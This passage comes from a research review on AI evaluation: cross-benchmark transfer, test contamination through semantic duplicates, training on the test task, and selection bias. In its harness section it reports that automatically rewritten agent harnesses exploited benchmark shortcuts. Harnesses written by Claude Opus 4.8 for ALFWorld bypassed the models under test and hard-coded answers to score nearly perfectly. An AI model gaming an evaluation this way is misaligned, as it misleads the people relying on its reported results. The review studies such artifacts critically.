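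The index gives each model a single capability number, C_m, so it cannot represent a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in code. A large gain on mathematics benchmarks raises C_m and therefore the model's expected score on every coding benchmark, even if its coding has not changed. The difference between the expected and actual scores shows where a model is unusually strong or weak.

The strength of the relationship also depends on which tests and models are compared. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 on seven benchmarks. The correlations calculated from its results are 0.87 between two search benchmarks, 0.57 between SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and −0.18 between SWE-bench Verified and MathHay, a set of mathematical questions about long documents. With ten models, the 95% interval for the last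 figure is about −0.7 to 0.5. All ten were fairly strong, and including very weak models as well would probably raise the correlations.

Even a perfect correlation between models' scores on two tasks would not show that training on one improves the other. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better at both mathematics and code, and developers with more money and staff usually work on both. These shared causes can make scores rise together even if training on mathematics does not improve performance on code.

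Training that improves a model's mathematics may not improve its coding, even if models that are better at one tend to be better at the other. Suppose a small model solves 20% of problems in each subject and a large one solves 60%. If training raises the small model's mathematics score to 40%, its coding score could stay at 20% rather than rise to 40% as the pattern across models would suggest. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on mathematics quadrupled the AIME score and lowered the coding score by about 8 points.

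### One agent with every tool

A model can also do well on each kind of task separately but worse when it has to work out which kind it faces. Li, Ming and colleagues built General AgentBench, released in February 2026, to test this. It draws 496 tasks from seven benchmarks, covering search, code, reasoning and tool use. In the separate setting, the agent has only the tools for the task's domain. In the shared setting, the harness offers the tools for all domains at once without identifying the task's domain.

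The table gives success in the separate and shared settings, in percent, averaged within each domain from the published scores.

| Model | Search | Code | Reasoning | Tool use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 → 39.1 | 45.4 → 39.3 | 64.0 → 64.0 | 78.3 → 45.8 | 60.9 → 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 → 21.7 | 26.9 → 26.9 | 61.3 → 24.0 | 66.1 → 56.8 | 44.4 → 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.6 → 21.2 | 23.1 → 10.8 | 47.3 → 46.7 | 44.7 → 40.1 | 32.9 → 29.7 |
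| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 → 34.7 | 49.2 → 48.5 | 32.0 → 36.0 | 73.0 → 60.7 | 45.1 → 45.0 |

The researchers report that every model's average fell from the separate setting to the shared setting, by between 7% and 31% in relative terms. The smallest fall, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to come from inconsistent weighting. Its published average for the separate setting, 48.4, weights all seven benchmarks equally, while its average for the shared setting weights the four domains equally. When both averages weight the domains equally, Claude Sonnet 4.5's hardly changes, but those of the other nine models still fall.

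Some search scores rose because the extra tools helped. In one task, an agent had to identify an AI model. With ordinary web search, it found only superficial information after six turns. In the shared setting, it discovered a tool that searches the model-hosting site Hugging Face directly, and used it to retrieve the details it needed.

General AgentBench changes the harness and does not train any models, so it does not measure transfer between task families. It does show that scores from separate tests can overstate how well an agent handles mixed requests. Describing every tool also makes the prompts longer, and the experiment does not separate the effect of length from the difficulty of choosing a tool. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text without any extra tools would help distinguish the two. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may show a smaller drop in scores.

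### Paid freelance work

Real jobs often combine task families in ways that benchmark designers did not plan. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Reviewers judged whether each result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

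Claude Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra, though it scores only 5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. One possible reason is that a client can reject a project because of one bad part. If a project had ten independent parts, raising the success rate on each from 86% to 92% would raise the share of projects completed from 22% to 43%.

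Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on the capabilities index. The tie does not guarantee equal success at freelance work, because the models may have different weaknesses.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is strong evidence that agents have become better at varied paid work, but it does not show how they improved. The models, their training data and their harnesses all changed during those 13 months, and developers may have trained newer models on similar projects. To measure transfer, a developer could train an agent on one kind of project, such as data analysis, and test it before and after the training on another, such as architectural drawing.

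## Is a held-out gain skill or familiarity with the test?

A before-and-after comparison can show that training raised an agent's score on tasks it had never seen, but the agent may have learned something much narrower than the skill of interest. The reasoning benchmark MuSR, for example, includes 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. For each story, a program builds a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, and a language model turns the tree into prose. A model trained on some of these stories can learn to check each suspect for those three things. That helps with held-out stories from the same program, but it may not help with a detective story that a person wrote.

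### Duplicates that filters miss

One source of such familiarity is the reworded test items that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Their search had three steps:

1. **Embed.** A model turned about 260 GB of training text, and every test item, into vectors.
2. **Match.** For each test item, the researchers took up to 100 texts with similar vectors from each of five training datasets.
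3. **Judge.** A Gemini model decided whether each pair were duplicates, and a second Gemini model rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.

They found duplicates for about 76% of CodeForces problems, as mentioned earlier, and at least one for every MBPP exercise. The table describes one MBPP exercise and its duplicate.

| | MBPP exercise | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Flatten a nested list | Return all the elements of a list that may contain other lists |
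| Method | Keeps a stack of lists still to unpack | Calls itself on each inner list |
| Result for [1, [2, [3, 4]], 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] |

The two programs share little text, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of such duplicates. The Olmo developers' own method removed 5.83% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates.

Developers still rely on text-matching filters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a search for shared eight-word sequences found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the training data. This suggests that copied text is rare, but it is weak evidence about semantic duplicates. Checking meaning is more practical for small training sets. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses both text matching and a semantic check to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items.

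Some of the duplicates look more like ordinary teaching material than leaked answers. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but noticing this takes skill. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the problems shared only an algorithm. The 76% figure therefore partly reflects how well the training data cover standard algorithms.

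### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent. The MuSR duplicates in the table are new stories based on the same facts.

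| Benchmark (related benchmark) | Training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
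| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Scores on both halves of MuSR rose by about 20 points, so almost none of the gain came from remembering particular stories. An ordinary held-out split can't detect this problem, because an evaluator who kept the second half out of training would find no duplicates of it in the training data and could easily mistake the 20-point gain for better reasoning. Dropping the duplicated items from the test wouldn't correct the score either, because the other items gained just as much.

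The effect varied by benchmark. Exact copies of MBPP exercises raised scores on the seen half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4. That gain is mostly memorisation, which a held-out split does reveal. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases hardly helped, and combining them with two other changes lowered scores on both halves by more than 8 points. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to Olmo, because its earlier training data contained copies of them.

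These models trained only on the benchmark's items, whereas real training data contain far fewer duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, including four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR stories. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the other 125 stories after ten passes through the data.

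| Model | Before | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

Each story has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%. All three models started at or near that level and may have been learning how to do the task at all. Part of Olmo's difference comes from the comparison model, which fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The rate of duplication is natural only for MBPP, whose exercises are so simple that many texts contain a solution. The search found no duplicates of MuSR stories in Olmo's data, so the experiment estimates what would happen if they were as common as duplicates of MBPP exercises.

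### Did the skill fail to transfer?

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They have good evidence from MuSR that gains extend within a benchmark, but much weaker evidence that they don't extend to related ones.

Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%. If those mysteries are far too hard for the model, a real improvement in its reasoning might not raise its score. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so it is a poor measure of whether a model has become better at logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best match of the three, since its tasks also involve writing short Python functions. After training on duplicates of MBPP exercises, the HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than the score on either half of MBPP. This rise suggests transfer, but its size is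 uncertain, with a standard error of about 5 points if the scores before and after training are treated as independent. The researchers acknowledge that their controls are weak and recommend reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

It is also unclear whether the training examples had to be duplicates to produce the gain. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo on the non-duplicate training texts closest to the test items and found no substantial gain. But for MuSR, the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled a MuSR story. A better comparison would use new stories from the same program that duplicate no test item. These might help as much as duplicates, because duplicates helped with unseen stories as much as with seen ones. In that case, even a perfect filter for duplicates would leave the model with an advantage from practising the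 same kind of task.

### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studied this advantage earlier. It defines "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a test's tasks during training, which requires no test items and breaks no rules. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further by selecting pretraining documents for their similarity to benchmark examples.

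They compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To separate the effect of newer training methods from that of more computation, they fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

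The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. The researchers also created a similar advantage among the older models by fine-tuning only some of them, then removed it by fine-tuning all the older models further.

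Equal scores after practice don't prove that the original difference was superficial, because hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples may have taught the weaker models some real mathematics. The evidence that format mattered is more direct for MMLU. Newer models had no significant advantage there when they were scored on the probability they gave each answer, without seeing the options listed together. On two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they had an advantage only when the options were listed as in MMLU. The newer models were therefore better at answering multiple-choice questions, but it isn't clear that they knew more.

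*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extends the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model for each benchmark before testing it. Agreement between rankings was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs on average instead of 76%. The new rankings compare how good models can become after fine-tuning, so they are less useful to someone who will use a model without further training.

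Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used reinforcement learning to give models practice without a separate training set. The models trained first on one question with a known answer, then on the test questions themselves, where they were rewarded for the answer they gave most often. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. After all the models had the same practice, this lead almost disappeared, though a version trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

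Qwen2.5-Math is an awkward choice for this experiment because it had memorised many competition problems, as described earlier. Training may have helped the base model retrieve those answers. Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and found almost the same accuracy on the other half, but a model that remembers problems from both halves would give the same result. They report a similar pattern for Llama models.

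The same approach could help explain transfer between environments. Suppose training in ALFWorld raises an agent's score in ScienceWorld. A researcher could give the original model and the trained one the same short practice in ScienceWorld and test both again. If the gap between their scores disappeared, the ALFWorld training had probably taught something quick to learn, such as how to write valid commands. If the gap remained, a more general skill would be a better explanation.

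### When the test chooses the model

Oracle model selection, described earlier, turns an out-of-distribution test into development data, whether developers use the score to choose a checkpoint, a prompt or a harness. Part of the resulting gain is luck. If a developer picks the best of K equally good checkpoints, its measured score will exceed its true score by an average of about

m_K · SE · √(1 − ρ)

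where m_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for ten), SE is the standard error of one score, and ρ is the correlation between the checkpoints' errors, which arises because they face the same tasks. On 61 held-out ALFWorld tasks, a score of 34% has a standard error of about 6 points. If ρ is 0.5, the best of ten checkpoints will look almost 7 points better than it is.

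The bias depends on how many options developers try and how large the test is. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that choosing the best checkpoint rather than stopping after a fixed amount of training raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep those that score well. Gains were larger on the tasks used for selection than on new tasks, by 10.8 points with the smallest task sets and 1.8 points with the largest.

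The rest of the gain comes from a real fit to the test. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its ScienceWorld score may get one that is unusually good at ScienceWorld. That checkpoint will keep its advantage on new ScienceWorld tasks but may lose it in other environments.

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined automatic methods that rewrite an agent's harness and keep the highest-scoring version. They split each gain into three parts: the loss when they removed benchmark-specific shortcuts, the amount the original harness gained when given as much computation as the new one, and the remainder, which is an upper limit on general improvement. Across 21 significant gains, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% and extra computation for 14%. Shortcuts explained about 89% of the gain in ALFWorld and 83% on LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, but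 only about 5% on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of these shortcuts worked equally well on held-out tasks. Many LiveMath questions include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option was the right answer whenever it appeared in the questions used for selection, and all three methods learned to choose it. With one such harness, a small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 test questions that included the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Choosing the option whenever it appears would score 43% on the test without any mathematics.

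In ALFWorld, the harnesses that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for the two smallest models stopped calling the models. One was a 503-line program with a table of likely places for 47 objects and fixed recipes, such as using the fridge to cool things. These harnesses scored almost perfectly on the test, even though the researchers had withheld several task types from the selection set. Opus may already have been very familiar with the benchmark. The scores on held-out task types do not measure the small models' ability to handle new tasks, because the harnesses did not use those models.

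The method finds only the shortcuts that its reviewers, an AI agent and a person, recognise. In two SWE-bench cases it found no shortcuts and no effect of extra computation, so it counted the whole gain as possible general improvement. But both harnesses did worse than the original harness on held-out tasks.

### A second, untouched test

The usual remedy is to choose using one set of tasks and report the score on another set not used in the choice. When Ding and colleagues chose harnesses by their scores on a separate validation set, the final test score rose in 10 of 16 cases and fell in six. The validation questions in LiveMath contained the same giveaway option, so they could not expose that shortcut.

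How different the second test needs to be depends on the claim. *HarnessFlow* (2026) divides each benchmark into tasks for selection and tasks for a single final evaluation. This split removes the effect of luck, but not of shortcuts that work throughout a benchmark. *MLExpert* (2026) describes freezing a program for solving AIME problems and then testing it on three other years of the competition. *MemoHarness* (2026) goes further, testing harnesses developed on one benchmark on six others, where some scores improved.

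*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three ways to select an image classifier, and the same methods apply to agents. Developers can choose a model using held-out data from the training environments. They can leave out each training environment in turn, train on the rest, and choose the settings with the best average score on the environments left out. They can also choose by the score in the test environment, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, and they ask researchers who do it to say so.

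A simpler option for agents is to keep a separate environment for model selection, as *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does with medical data. For example, a developer could train in ALFWorld, choose a checkpoint by its score in TextCraft, and run only that checkpoint in ScienceWorld.

ScienceWorld also becomes development data once its score influences the developer's next choice, for example if the developer sees a low score, changes the training and tests again. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest limiting how often developers can query a test, or adding random noise to the reported scores so that each query reveals less.
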